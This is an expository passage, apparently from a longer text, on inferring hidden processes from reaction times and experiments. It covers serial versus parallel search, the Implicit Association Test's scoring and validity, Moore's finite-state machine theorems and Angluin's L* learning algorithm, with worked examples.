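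Other researchers noticed the problem soon after 1966, and Townsend showed in 1971 and 1972 that serial and parallel systems could each imitate the other. According to his 1990 review, a rising straight line is evidence of limited capacity, which may come from a serial search, a parallel one or a mixture. A flat line can be much stronger evidence against a serial search, which should take longer when it has to cover more items.

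Townsend complained that many psychologists nevertheless kept treating straight lines as proof of serial search. Some defended serial search as the simpler explanation, but he thought they tended to slip from "as if serial" to "serial" when nobody challenged them. Sternberg did not abandon his account. His publications include a 1998 conference poster comparing serial and shared-capacity parallel operations, and a 2016 article called *In defence of high-speed memory scanning*.

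### Slowing one comparison at a time

To tell the two systems apart, an experimenter can change how long each comparison takes as well as how many there are. Sternberg took a step in this direction in 1969 with his *additive factors method*. Suppose that blurring the test digit adds 60 milliseconds whether a person has memorised one digit or six. The effects of blurring and of the number of digits then add up, which suggests that reading the digit and searching memory are separate stages. But Sternberg assumed that the stages happen in sequence, and other arrangements can produce the same result, as *Small is beautiful*, an article on experiments with few participants, explains. In a network where some stages run in series and others in parallel, two effects can add up if the stages they act on both lie on the path that determines the total time.

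Townsend and others worked out what each arrangement predicts when an experimenter slows two processes separately. For a memory search, the experimenter can give a person two items to remember and then show a test item that matches neither. An item takes longer to rule out if it resembles the test item, so *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* uses resemblance to make each comparison slow or fast. There are four combinations, and the experimenter measures the average reaction time (RT) for each and computes

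contrast = RT(slow, slow) − RT(slow, fast) − RT(fast, slow) + RT(fast, fast)

Suppose a fast comparison takes 100 milliseconds and a slow one 200. A serial search that has to finish both takes 400 milliseconds for two slow items, 300 for one slow and one fast, and 200 for two fast. The contrast is 400 − 300 − 300 + 200 = 0, because slowing an item costs 100 milliseconds whatever the other item is doing. Here are the predictions for four systems:

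| System | Slow, slow | Slow, fast | Fast, slow | Fast, fast | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, finishes both | 400 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Serial, stops after one (either first) | 200 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Parallel, finishes both | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Parallel, stops after one | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | +100 |

If a parallel system must finish both items before answering, one slow item already delays the answer, so slowing the other adds nothing. If it stops when the first item is finished, the response time rises only when both are slow. The time for seeing and moving cancels out because it is added twice and subtracted twice in the contrast. The contrast keeps the same sign under each stopping rule when the comparison times vary at random, as long as they are independent of each other.

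The experimenter therefore needs to know the stopping rule, and can often set it by choosing the task. A person must consider both items to answer "neither of them" correctly, but can answer "at least one" as soon as one item matches.

The method also needs *selective influence*, which means that whatever the experimenter does to slow one comparison must leave the time of the other unchanged. This assumption matters because the exact imitation described above violates it. Suppose, with the same numbers, that two parallel comparisons share one fixed capacity. With one slow and one fast item, each comparison at first runs at half speed. The fast one finishes after 200 milliseconds, when the slow one is half done. The slow one then runs at full speed and finishes 100 milliseconds later, for a total of 300. Two slow items take 400 milliseconds and two fast ones take 200. These are exactly the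 serial times, so the contrast is again 0.

Selective influence fails here because a slow comparison takes 300 milliseconds when the other comparison is fast and 400 when the other is also slow. *Understanding Systems Factorial Technology (SFT)*, an online introduction to the method, recommends checking part of the assumption by confirming that people answer fastest with two fast items and slowest with two slow ones. The shared-capacity system would pass that check even though it violates selective influence.

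A contrast of zero is therefore weaker evidence for a serial search than it seems. It does rule out independent parallel comparisons that slow down as their number grows, which could also have produced Sternberg's straight line. A clearly positive or negative contrast is more decisive, because no serial system with selective influence would produce one.

### Using the whole distribution

In 1995 Townsend and Georgie Nozawa extended the method from average reaction times, which discard most of the information in the data, to the full distribution. In their task, one or two dots of light might appear, each bright or dim, and people responded as soon as they detected any light. The bright and dim dots took the place of the fast and slow items.

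For each combination, let S(t) be the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded at time t. The contrast then becomes a curve:

C(t) = S(slow, slow) − S(slow, fast) − S(fast, slow) + S(fast, fast)

with each S taken at time t. In the serial example that finishes both items, nobody has responded before 200 milliseconds, so the curve is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds the responses to two fast items are complete and the others are not, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Between 300 and 400 only the responses to two slow items are still to come, which gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The curve dips below zero and then rises above it by the same amount.

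The curve only goes negative for the parallel system that waits for both, only goes positive for the parallel system that stops after one, and stays at zero for the serial system that stops after one. Researchers can therefore tell the two serial systems apart, even though the contrast of the averages is zero for both. Real curves have smoother edges. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, a 2025 study that applies the method to faces, explains that the area between the curve and the horizontal axis, counting the part below as negative, equals the contrast of the averages.

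The study also describes the curve for a *coactive* system, which pools the evidence from both items into one total before deciding. That curve dips slightly below zero and then becomes mostly positive, while the curve for separate parallel comparisons that stop at the first never dips below zero.

The dot task also measures capacity separately. If S_A and S_B are the proportions still unanswered at time t when only one dot appears, and S_AB is the proportion when both do, the *capacity coefficient* is

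log S_AB / (log S_A + log S_B)

The capacity coefficient equals 1 when two independent detectors each work as fast together as alone, falls below 1 when they slow down, and rises above 1 when they speed up. In the exponential example, where both dots share a fixed total rate v, all three proportions are e^(−vt), so the coefficient is ½. It is also ½ for a serial system that checks one dot and stops. *Understanding Systems Factorial Technology* says the whole method avoids the problem of one model imitating another, but this is true only for systems that meet the method's assumptions. A parallel system that divides a fixed capacity and reassigns whatever becomes free produces the same curve and the same averages as a serial system.

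Other tests have therefore been useful, and Townsend reviewed several. In one, every item on the screen is a target, and people respond as soon as they detect one. A serial search takes the same time for one target as for five, because it stops after the first. Many parallel searches get faster with more targets, since the quickest of five detections usually finishes sooner than a single detection would. Townsend judged that the results mostly favoured parallel processing.

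In another test, the experimenter shows five items either together for 200 milliseconds or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. If people process the items serially, they have only about 40 milliseconds per item when the items appear together, so they should make more mistakes than when the items appear one at a time. Two such experiments, from 1969 and 1972, supported parallel processing, but a different test suggested that people match complicated patterns serially. All these experiments used visual displays, and people may search a memorised list differently.

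### A search among 320,000 pixels

In *Distributional signatures of computation*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to a much larger search. They asked people to find an emoticon, 7 pixels by 7, hidden in a field of random black and white pixels. The field ranged from 400 pixels to nearly 320,000. To remove the time needed to draw the image and move the mouse, they used Donders's subtraction. They also timed people finding a bright pink version of the emoticon, which stands out at once, and subtracted those times.

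The researchers compared the human times with three computer models:

- The *random sampler* takes noisy readings at randomly chosen locations. It keeps a running estimate of where the target is and stops when one location is probable enough.
- The *guided sampler* works the same way, but takes its next reading at the location that currently seems most likely.
- The *spiking neural network*, a network whose units send brief pulses, processes a window of 90 by 90 pixels at a time. It checks many positions in the window at once, then repeats the check if something matches. It chooses each window at random and keeps no record of where it has already searched.

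The average search time rose roughly linearly with the number of pixels for all three models and the human. The models' slopes could not be compared with the human's, because nobody knows how many milliseconds a model step corresponds to.

A simplified search shows how the distribution of search times can distinguish systems that the averages do not. Suppose a target is in one of an image's 40 windows. Someone who checks the windows in order needs 20.5 checks on average and never more than 40. Someone who picks windows at random, forgetting which ones he has checked, needs 40 on average. He is more likely to find the target on the first check than on any other, yet about 13 percent of his searches take more than 80. Doubling the number of windows roughly doubles both averages, but the distributions differ. The orderly search is equally likely to end at any check up to its limit, while the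 random one produces many short searches and a long tail of slow ones.

Many of the human's searches were short, with a long tail of slower ones. To compare the shape of this distribution with the models', van Valkenhoef and colleagues divided each time by the number of pixels, which let them pool images of different sizes. The spiking network fitted best, followed by the guided sampler. The random sampler fitted worst, partly because its shortest times grew with image size and the human's did not.

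One participant, who completed 1,398 trials, supplied all the human data in the plots that show the straight line and the shape of the distribution. The researchers left this person out of the formal comparison and used the other 93 participants, who completed about 171 trials each. Two statistical measures ranked the models in the same order. The ranking is based on data from more people than the plots are, but with so few trials per person, the researchers had to pool across sizes. They recruited partly through physics groups at the University of Vienna and the Mental Calculation World Cup, so the participants may be unusually good at tasks like this one.

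The ranking covers only three models, which differ in several ways. The spiking network differs from the two samplers in what it remembers, but it also takes in a whole window at a time and ends with a verification step that requires more processing for larger images. Any of these differences could explain its better fit, and the researchers would have to change them one at a time to find out which does. They acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions, so a model outside these three might fit the human times just as well.

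## The Implicit Association Test

Investigators can also use reaction times to estimate how strongly a person links two ideas, even if the person never names them. Jung timed the answers that people gave to single words. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words into categories instead of giving their own answers, and the investigator infers associations from how fast they sort. The IAT has become one of the most widely used tests in psychology. *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences*, a 2025 review of the test and two related ones, counted 3,795 peer-reviewed publications in one database.

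*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test with a thought experiment. Suppose someone has to say "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female faces, and also respond to names shown between the faces. The task is easy if male names also get "hello", but hard if female names do, because the person already links the names with the faces. The extra time and errors measure that link.

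### The procedure

In the flower and insect version, words appear one at a time on a screen, and the person presses a left or a right key to sort each one. There are five steps:

| Step | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flower | insect |
| 2 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 | flower or pleasant | insect or unpleasant |
| 4 | insect | flower |
| 5 | insect or pleasant | flower or unpleasant |

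Steps 1, 2 and 4 teach the person the keys. In steps 3 and 5, names of flowers and insects alternate with pleasant and unpleasant words, for example "tulip", "rotten", "wasp", "peace". The two steps use the same words and differ only in which category shares a key with the pleasant words. If a person takes 750 milliseconds per word in step 3 and 900 in step 5, the *IAT effect* is 150 milliseconds in favour of flowers. Half the participants get the insect and pleasant pairing first.

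Greenwald and colleagues ran three experiments with students. In the first, 32 students sorted flowers and insects, then musical instruments and weapons. The second compared how 16 Korean American and 15 Japanese American students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames. In the third, 26 White students sorted first names that other students had judged typical of Black or White Americans.

| Comparison | Faster when pleasant words shared a key with | Average difference |
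|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | flowers | 167 ms |
| Instruments, weapons | instruments | 186 ms |
| Korean, Japanese names | the student's own group | 105 ms |
| White, Black names | White names | 179 ms |

The results for flowers and instruments were as expected, and the test included them because they were predictable. The third experiment attracted the most attention. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 students rated the two racial groups equally or rated Black people higher, but only one sorted faster when Black names shared a key with pleasant words.

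### The score

A difference in milliseconds is a poor way to compare people, because people who respond slowly tend to have bigger differences whatever they are sorting. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, measured this effect using data from a public website where visitors took a test on the US presidential candidates George W. Bush and Al Gore. Among strong supporters of either man, the slowest twentieth seemed to prefer their candidate about six times as strongly as the fastest twentieth. They then divided each person's difference by the spread of that person's own times to get a *D score*, which cut the ratio to 1.4.

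By then the test had seven blocks, because each combined step now had a 20-word practice block and a 40-word test block. The practice blocks are numbers 3 and 6, and the test blocks are 4 and 7. The scoring goes like this:

1. Discard any time over 10 seconds. Discard the person if more than a tenth of the times are under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for real sorting.
2. Replace the time of each wrong answer with the average time for correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds.
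3. Subtract the average time for block 3 from that for block 6, and the average for block 4 from that for block 7.
4. Divide each difference by the standard deviation of all the times in the two blocks it came from.
5. Average the two results.

Here is a miniature example with invented times, four words per block and no mistakes:

| Block | Pleasant words share a key with | Times (ms) | Average |
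|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | flowers | 600, 700, 800, 1100 | 800 |
| 6 | insects | 700, 800, 1000, 1300 | 950 |
| 4 | flowers | 600, 600, 700, 900 | 700 |
| 7 | insects | 600, 700, 900, 1000 | 800 |

The eight times in the practice blocks, 3 and 6, have a standard deviation of 237.5, which gives 150 / 237.5 = 0.63. The eight times in blocks 4 and 7 have a standard deviation of 160.4, which gives 100 / 160.4 = 0.62. The D score is the average of the two unrounded ratios, 0.63 in favour of flowers.

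The gap between the two blocks adds to the spread in D's divisor, whereas the divisor of the effect size d uses only the spread within each condition. If someone took exactly 700 milliseconds for every word in one block and exactly 900 in the other, every time would lie 100 milliseconds from the overall average, and D would be 200 / 100 = 2. This is why D ranges from about −2 to +2.

### From times to an attitude

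Three inferences lead from the sorting times to a statement about what someone likes:

1. She sorts faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, so she finds that pairing easier.
2. She finds it easier, so she associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than she does insects.
3. She associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly, so she likes flowers more.

The design supports the first inference well, because the same person sorts the same words in both pairings. But people get used to whichever pairing they do first, which affects the result. In the original experiment with flowers and instruments, the average effect was 223 milliseconds when the easier pairing came first and 129 when it came second. Test designers can reduce this order effect by adding practice before the second pairing.

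The evidence for the second inference comes from cases where the answer is known in advance. Almost everyone prefers flowers to insects, and the test shows the same preference. Korean American and Japanese American students scored in opposite directions on the same names, and the gap was wider among students who had more family and friends from their own background and knew more of its language. Greenwald and colleagues also considered whether people might sort familiar words faster. They acknowledged that White students knew the White names better, but the insect and weapon words were more common in English than the flower and instrument words, so familiarity could not explain all the results.

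Even if the second inference holds, the score does not fix the underlying associations. As a simplification, suppose the ease of a pairing is the sum of the strengths of the two links it uses. The score then reflects

(flower–pleasant + insect–unpleasant) − (insect–pleasant + flower–unpleasant)

The score is a single difference, so the four association strengths can't be worked out from it. Someone who loves flowers and has no feelings about insects could get the same score as someone who has no feelings about flowers and hates insects.

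For the third inference, researchers can compare the score with what people say about their attitudes. In the 2003 website data, D scores correlated with stated preferences at about .78 for Bush and Gore, .36 for race and .17 for age. The correlation for the candidates is strong evidence that the test can detect an attitude. The lower correlations could arise because people hide their attitudes about race and age or don't know them, in which case the test detects something that a questionnaire misses. They could also arise because the score measures something other than an attitude. Correlations with self-report can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers also checked whether people get the same score when they retake the test and whether the score predicts their behavior.

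### Taking the test twice

Greenwald and Lai (2020) pooled the evidence on reliability in *Implicit Social Cognition*, and Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*. In 257 studies, the parts of a single test agreed well, with an average internal consistency of .80. In 58 studies, the average correlation between scores from two occasions was .50.

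If the test-retest correlation is .50 and scores follow a bell curve, one in three people who score above average the first time will score below average the second time. About a third of all people will move by more than one standard deviation, even if nothing about them has changed.

Critics put the retest correlation for the race test lower. *Defund implicit bias research* (2020), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, cites a correlation of .4 for tests taken within a few hours of each other, and .22 to .30 in a study that tested several hundred people over a few days. That study used fewer trials than the standard test, which probably explains part of the gap.

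Averaging repeated tests helps. If one test has reliability r, the average of k tests has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .50 and k = 8 this comes to .89, the same figure Greenwald and colleagues report for the average of eight tests spread over two years. They compare averaging tests to taking blood pressure several times.

A test can give a very dependable result for a group and still have low reliability for individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If everyone liked flowers equally, every experiment would find the flower effect, but the reliability would be zero because people's scores would differ only by noise. *Are we capturing individual differences*, a 2025 article on tests of social abilities, describes this as a common problem, since psychologists choose tasks that give the same effect in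 nearly everyone, and these tasks are bad at telling people apart.

### Scores and behaviour

Three large reviews have pooled studies that measured both IAT scores and behaviour, such as how far a person sat from a Black stranger, how they judged a job applicant or how they voted. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that a person with an above-average score is also above average on the behaviour, assuming both follow bell curves. A test unrelated to the behaviour would give 50 percent.

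| Review | Reports | Topics | Average correlation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 122 | nine, from race to consumer choice | .274 | 59% |
| 2013 | 46 | race and ethnicity | .148 (Black and White groups) | 55% |
| 2019 | 217 | behaviour towards social groups | about .10 | 53% |

The review *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) also found that questionnaires did better than the IAT overall, with an average correlation of .361. The exception was race, where the IAT reached .236 and questionnaires .117. Many people took this as proof that the test could find prejudice that people would not admit.

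Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, disagreed. They called IATs "poor predictors" of everything except brain activity and found them no better than simple questionnaires. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, traced most of the disagreement to which correlations each team counted. The 2009 team counted a correlation only if theory or the original researchers gave a reason to expect one. Oswald's team counted correlations with any behaviour that could arguably show discrimination, including 33 with how people treated or judged White people, which averaged about zero. Under the 2009 rule, Oswald's data give a correlation of .204 for race.

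Both rules are reasonable, but for different purposes. The 2009 rule suits someone who wants to know whether the test predicts behaviour where it should. One weakness is that researchers may become surer of what they expected once they have seen their results. Oswald's rule better fits the position of an employer or a court that wants to know who will discriminate but does not know beforehand which behaviour will matter.

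Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, had far more data, from 36,071 people. The team included Greenwald and his colleague Mahzarin Banaji. After allowing for measurement error, they found that the IAT and questionnaires each predicted some behaviour that the other did not (.14 and .11). Results varied so much that a new study might find anything from −.14 to .32. Thirteen results from studies with the most favourable methods averaged .37, and six from studies with the least favourable averaged .02. The typical study had only 40 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation below about .43. Kurdi and colleagues wrote that many of these studies should never have been done.

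The .37 figure is encouraging for the IAT, but Kurdi's team found the favourable combination after looking at the data, and the figure comes from only 13 results. A large new study designed in advance to use that combination would give much better evidence.

Researchers also disagree about how much a correlation of .10 matters. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued that small effects add up when they touch many people, or the same person repeatedly. For example, if bias lowers an applicant's chance of passing each of five selection stages from 50 to 48 percent, the applicant becomes 18 percent less likely to pass all five. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the social significance of such small effects is unknown. Schimmack raised the more basic objection on Replication Index that the argument treats the score as a cause of behaviour, which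 a correlation does not show.

One way to test whether the associations measured by the IAT influence behaviour is to change people's scores and see whether their behaviour changes too. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change scores on the IAT and similar tests. The procedures changed scores, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They changed behaviour only trivially, and Forscher and colleagues found no evidence that changes in scores led to changes in behaviour.

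This counts against short training sessions that aim to reduce discrimination by reducing implicit bias, but it is weaker evidence about whether the associations matter. Even if a correlation of .10 between scores and behaviour were entirely causal, moving scores by 0.3 standard deviations would move behaviour by only 0.03 standard deviations, and an experiment would need around 35,000 people to detect that reliably. Most of the studies also tried one brief intervention and measured its immediate effect, while associations that build up over years may take longer to change.

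### Other explanations of the same score

In 2001 the psychologists Klaus Rothermund and Dirk Wentura proposed that people sort items by how much they stand out. Insects may attract more attention than flowers, and unpleasant words more than pleasant ones. When insects and unpleasant words share a key, a person can press that key for anything that stands out, without associating insects with unpleasantness. In later experiments, Rothermund and Wentura found IAT effects with neutral categories that differed only in how much they stood out.

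The defenders' best reply is the test on Bush and Gore. Supporters of the two men had opposite scores, so salience can explain the results only if each side found the other's candidate more striking, in which case what stands out depends on what people like. The reply works less well for race, where unfamiliar names might stand out to nearly all White participants. Greenwald and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that a wholly unfamiliar category will wrongly look disliked and recommend against testing one, but that the individual words need not be very familiar as long as people can sort them easily.

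Another explanation is that the test partly measures a general skill at switching between tasks. When flowers share a key with pleasant words, a person can sort everything by one rule, as good or bad. When insects share that key, she has to keep switching between two rules, and some people are better at this than others. In the original experiment, students' scores for flowers and insects correlated at about .58 with their scores for instruments and weapons, which would make sense if something besides the particular associations affected both. Sam McFarland and Zachary Crouch found in 2002 that scores on tests of racism and self-esteem correlated with scores on control tests unrelated to either.

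Cai, Sriram and colleagues reanalysed those data in *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound* and found that the D score removed the link with speed. That deals with people who are slow at everything, but not necessarily with people who are slow only at switching. Researchers have also tried to separate the parts with mathematical models, such as the one in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2023), which treats each response as the result of several processes. Slow switching is mostly a problem for comparing one person with another. It can make an effect larger or smaller, but it does not easily explain the effect's direction, because the shortcut only works for someone who already thinks of flowers as good.

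A third possibility is that the score reflects what people know about their culture. Someone can know that films and newspapers often link Black men with crime, and reject the link, but still sort faster when the two share a key. In 2004 the psychologists Michael Olson and Russell Fazio designed a "personalized" version of the test, which replaces "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like" to draw out the person's own view. Defenders of the test partly concede the point. Its website told visitors that many people who show an automatic preference for White people are not prejudiced in the ordinary sense, because they do not endorse it. But defenders argue that an association can affect behaviour wherever it came from. Kurdi's results give this some support, since variants of the test, including the personalized one, predicted behaviour less well (.055) than the standard test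 did (.101), although the lower figure pools several variants.

Keith Payne and colleagues proposed the last explanation in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017). They argued that the test mostly measures which associations a person's surroundings have brought to mind at that moment, which makes bias more a property of places than of people. On this view, one person's score changes from day to day because the situation does, while the average for a city or country is stable because its inhabitants share surroundings that change slowly.

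Noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose, hypothetically, that individual D scores within a county have a standard deviation of 0.4, while the true county averages have a standard deviation of only 0.05. With 1,000 people tested in each county, the error in a county's average is about 0.013, and two separate samples would rank the counties in nearly the same order, with a correlation of .94. This would happen whether the differences lay in the situation or in the people. Greenwald and colleagues agree with Paul Connor and Ellen Evers, who concluded in a 2020 study that the test measures stable properties of people, with a lot of noise. Scores taken far apart in time also agree about as well as scores taken within two days, which is harder to explain if the situation keeps changing. But people may mostly stay in the same surroundings, so an experimenter would have to test people who move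 to separate the two explanations.

### Groups and individuals

A group average can show that a difference in sorting speed is real, because the noise in individual scores largely cancels out. Averaging does not remove effects that influence everyone in the same direction. If unfamiliar names slow all 26 students a little, testing 26,000 students will give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of association and unfamiliarity.

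Counting how many people are biased is harder than measuring an average, because it depends on which score means "no preference". Greenwald and colleagues found that the average race score on the website was about one standard deviation from zero, in favour of White people. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of visitors were on that side of zero. The psychologist Hart Blanton and others argued in 2015 that the neutral point for race is about half a standard deviation higher, which would reduce the figure to about 69 percent.

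The defenders tested the zero point using sets of three related associations. Women who link "female" with "good" tend to link themselves with "good", because they link themselves with "female". In a group that on average has no link between "self" and "female", the other two scores should not be correlated. A 2020 analysis of 36 studies, with 9,808 people, found that the correlations vanished almost exactly where the third score averaged zero. This is good evidence for the zero point in general, but the studies covered many topics, so an error specific to the race test could have gone unnoticed.

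A single score is weak evidence of one person's attitude. Greenwald, who invented the test, and his colleagues say that a retest correlation of .50 is too low to diagnose an individual's attitude from one test. The website still told each visitor whether their result was "slight", "medium" or "strong", while warning that it might not be valid. Schimmack has objected on Replication Index that this kind of feedback gives people an inflated idea of what they can learn from the test.

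The distinction between comparing groups and assessing individuals matters most in clinics. *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth*, a 2026 study of young people who had attempted suicide more than once, used a version of the test that pairs "me" and "not me" with "life" and "death". The researchers cited the average retest correlation of .50 and took one baseline measurement instead of two. That reliability may be enough to compare groups, but if one patient's score moved by a full standard deviation, a clinician could not tell from that alone whether the patient had changed.

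## A machine with a finite number of states

This kind of reasoning is hard to apply to people because they remember earlier stimuli, they change from day to day, and nobody can list all the minds they might have. A machine with a finite number of states is simple enough for mathematicians to prove what an outside experimenter can learn about it. Edward Moore proved such results in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), where he compared the experimenter to a psychiatrist questioning a patient.

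A machine in Moore's sense has a finite set of states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a *transition table*, which gives the next state for each combination of present state and input. The output depends only on the present state. This is the table for his main example, machine A, which has four states. Its inputs and outputs are both 0 or 1, with the output shown here as a lamp that is off or on.

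| State | Lamp | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | off | q4 | q3 |
| q2 | off | q1 | q3 |
| q3 | off | q4 | q4 |
| q4 | on | q2 | q2 |

### Finding the starting state

Suppose the experimenter has this table but does not know which state the machine is in. The lamp identifies q4 at once. To separate the other three, he has to give an input and watch the lamp:

| Starting state | Lamp at first | Lamp after 0 | Lamp after 1 |
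|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | off | on | off |
| q2 | off | off | off |
| q3 | off | on | on |
| q4 | on | off | off |

No two rows are the same, so for any two states there is an input that tells them apart. But he has only one machine and can give it only one first input. If he starts with 0, q1 and q3 both light the lamp and move to q4. After that, no later input can show which of the two the machine started in, even if he chooses it based on earlier responses. If he starts with 1, q1 and q2 give the same response and both move to q3. So if the machine started in q1, he will always have two possibilities left.

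With two copies of the machine in the same unknown state, an experimenter could give 0 to one and 1 to the other and determine that state from their outputs. Moore called this a multiple experiment, and an experiment on one copy a simple one. Ashby's remedy of testing a fresh individual has a weaker requirement, since two people are rarely in the same state.

The experimenter can, however, find out which state the machine ends in. When the lamp is dark and the experimenter inputs 0, a lit lamp afterwards means the machine is in q4, and a dark one means it is in q1. Moore proved that if every two states of a machine with n states can be told apart, some experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs reveals the final state.

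*Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes how physicists used the result about starting states as a small-scale model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its momentum. In machine A, too, making one measurement rules out the other.

### States that no experiment can separate

Machine A has no redundant states, but adding one is easy. Let q5 be a duplicate of q2, with the lamp off and the same next states, and let q4 move to q5 instead of q2 when the input is 1. The new machine has five states, but no sequence of inputs can distinguish it from Machine A.

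Anyone with the full table can remove such duplicates by grouping the states that respond identically to every sequence of inputs, then treating each group as one state. The resulting machine behaves like the original and has the fewest states possible for that behaviour. Calude and colleagues proved, using only the machine's responses, that this smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states. Engineers have a similar result for linear systems with continuous signals.

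Renaming the states is a *symmetry*, a change to a system's internals that leaves every output the same. Moore's experimenter can therefore identify at most the smallest machine with the observed behaviour, up to renaming its states. He cannot learn whether the box contains duplicate states.

### Why no finite experiment is enough

Moore's second theorem drops the assumption that the experimenter has the machine's table. By this theorem, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could distinguish from the first.

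The proof builds such a machine. Take any machine S with n states, and an experiment that never gives a copy more than k inputs. Then:

1. Make k + 1 copies of S's table, in layers numbered 0 to k.
2. Whenever an input arrives, move to the state that S would move to, but in the next layer up. The layer number counts the inputs so far.
3. Add one last layer in which the lamp does the opposite of what it does in S. Once the machine reaches this layer, it stays there.

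The new machine T has n(k + 2) states. If it starts in layer 0, its lamp matches S's for the first k inputs and differs from the next input on. Testing a thousand copies would not help an experimenter tell T from S, because the two match for every sequence of k inputs. For machine A and an experiment of a thousand inputs, T has 4,008 states.

Moore concluded that nobody can identify a completely unknown machine by experiment. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, writes that observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. He adds that scientists can still build and test models, and that this limit undermines only the assumption that a model which fits the observations is complete.

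T seems contrived, which is a fair reason to bet against it. But this reason rests on an assumption about which machines people tend to build or meet, and the experimenter has to supply that assumption himself.

### When the number of states has a limit

The trick in the proof needs more states for longer experiments. It fails if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states, because only finitely many machines are then possible.

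If two states of a machine with n states can be told apart, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will do it, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. This can be shown by sorting the states into groups by their lamp, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members lead to different groups after the same input. Each round of splitting accounts for one more input. If a round changes nothing, no later round will either, and there can never be more than n groups, so the process ends within n − 1 rounds.

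Moore used this to show that the experimenter can identify the smallest machine with a single copy, under these conditions:

- He knows the number of states n, the number of inputs m and the number of outputs p.
- The machine has no duplicate states.
- The machine is *strongly connected*, meaning that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other.

In principle he can list every machine that meets the conditions, in every state it might be in. As long as the list contains two different machines, some input sequence makes them respond differently, and applying it eliminates at least one entry. Strong connection matters because without it the machine might enter a state from which it cannot get back to earlier ones, as Ashby's box did when it left state g.

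Moore's upper limit on the number of inputs is

n^(nm + 2) × pⁿ / n!

This limit is roughly the number of candidates times n². A four-state machine with two inputs and two outputs has 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 possible tables, or about 43,700 if tables that differ only in the names of their states count as one. The limit is then about 699,000 inputs. It rises to 65 million for five states and more than 10¹⁸ for ten.

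A reset button, which returns the box to a fixed starting state, makes the work much shorter. If two four-state machines behave differently after a reset, they do so within seven inputs, because they have eight states between them. The experimenter can therefore learn everything the machine can do from its starting state by trying all 128 sequences of seven inputs, 896 inputs in total. But the number of sequences still doubles with each extra input, and testing a ten-state machine this way would take 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs.

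### Angluin's learning algorithm

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), the computer scientist Dana Angluin described an algorithm, L*, that needs far fewer questions and no limit on the number of states. Its learner may ask a teacher two kinds of question:

- A *membership question* asks how the machine responds to one sequence of inputs, starting from a reset.
- An *equivalence question* puts forward a complete machine and asks whether it behaves exactly like the hidden one. If it does not, the teacher gives a sequence on which the two differ, called a *counterexample*.

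Consider a lamp with two buttons, a and b, that is lit after a reset. While it is lit, either button puts it out. While it is dark, a lights it and b does nothing. This is a two-state machine that Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, use as an illustration. The learner knows only that there are two buttons, and asks five membership questions:

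| Presses after a reset | Lamp |
|---|---|
| none | on |
| a | off |
| b | off |
| a, a | on |
| a, b | off |

After one press of button a, the lamp is off, so that press must have led to a second state. From this state, the learner tries both buttons: a turns the lamp on, and b leaves it off. Both responses are already in the table, so the learner has no reason yet to add a third state. The simplest machine that fits has one lit state and one dark state. The learner proposes this machine, and the teacher confirms it.

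A different box has a lamp that is lit when a and b have each been pressed an even number of times. This was Angluin's own example, and it has four states. Its responses to the five questions are the same, so the learner makes the same guess, which is now wrong. The teacher might return the counterexample b, b, after which the lamp would be dark under the guess but is actually lit.

The learner adds this sequence to its table, along with the shorter sequence that begins it, and compares the states that a and b lead to. Pressing a once more lights the lamp in one case but not in the other, so they are different states. A guess with three states follows. It fails on b, a, b, which shows that the state after b, a is different again. The learner now has four states, each with its own pattern of responses:

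| State reached by | No further press | Then a | Then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| no presses | on | off | off |
| a | off | on | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| b, a | off | off | off |

The teacher confirms the fourth state's machine as correct, and the learner stops.

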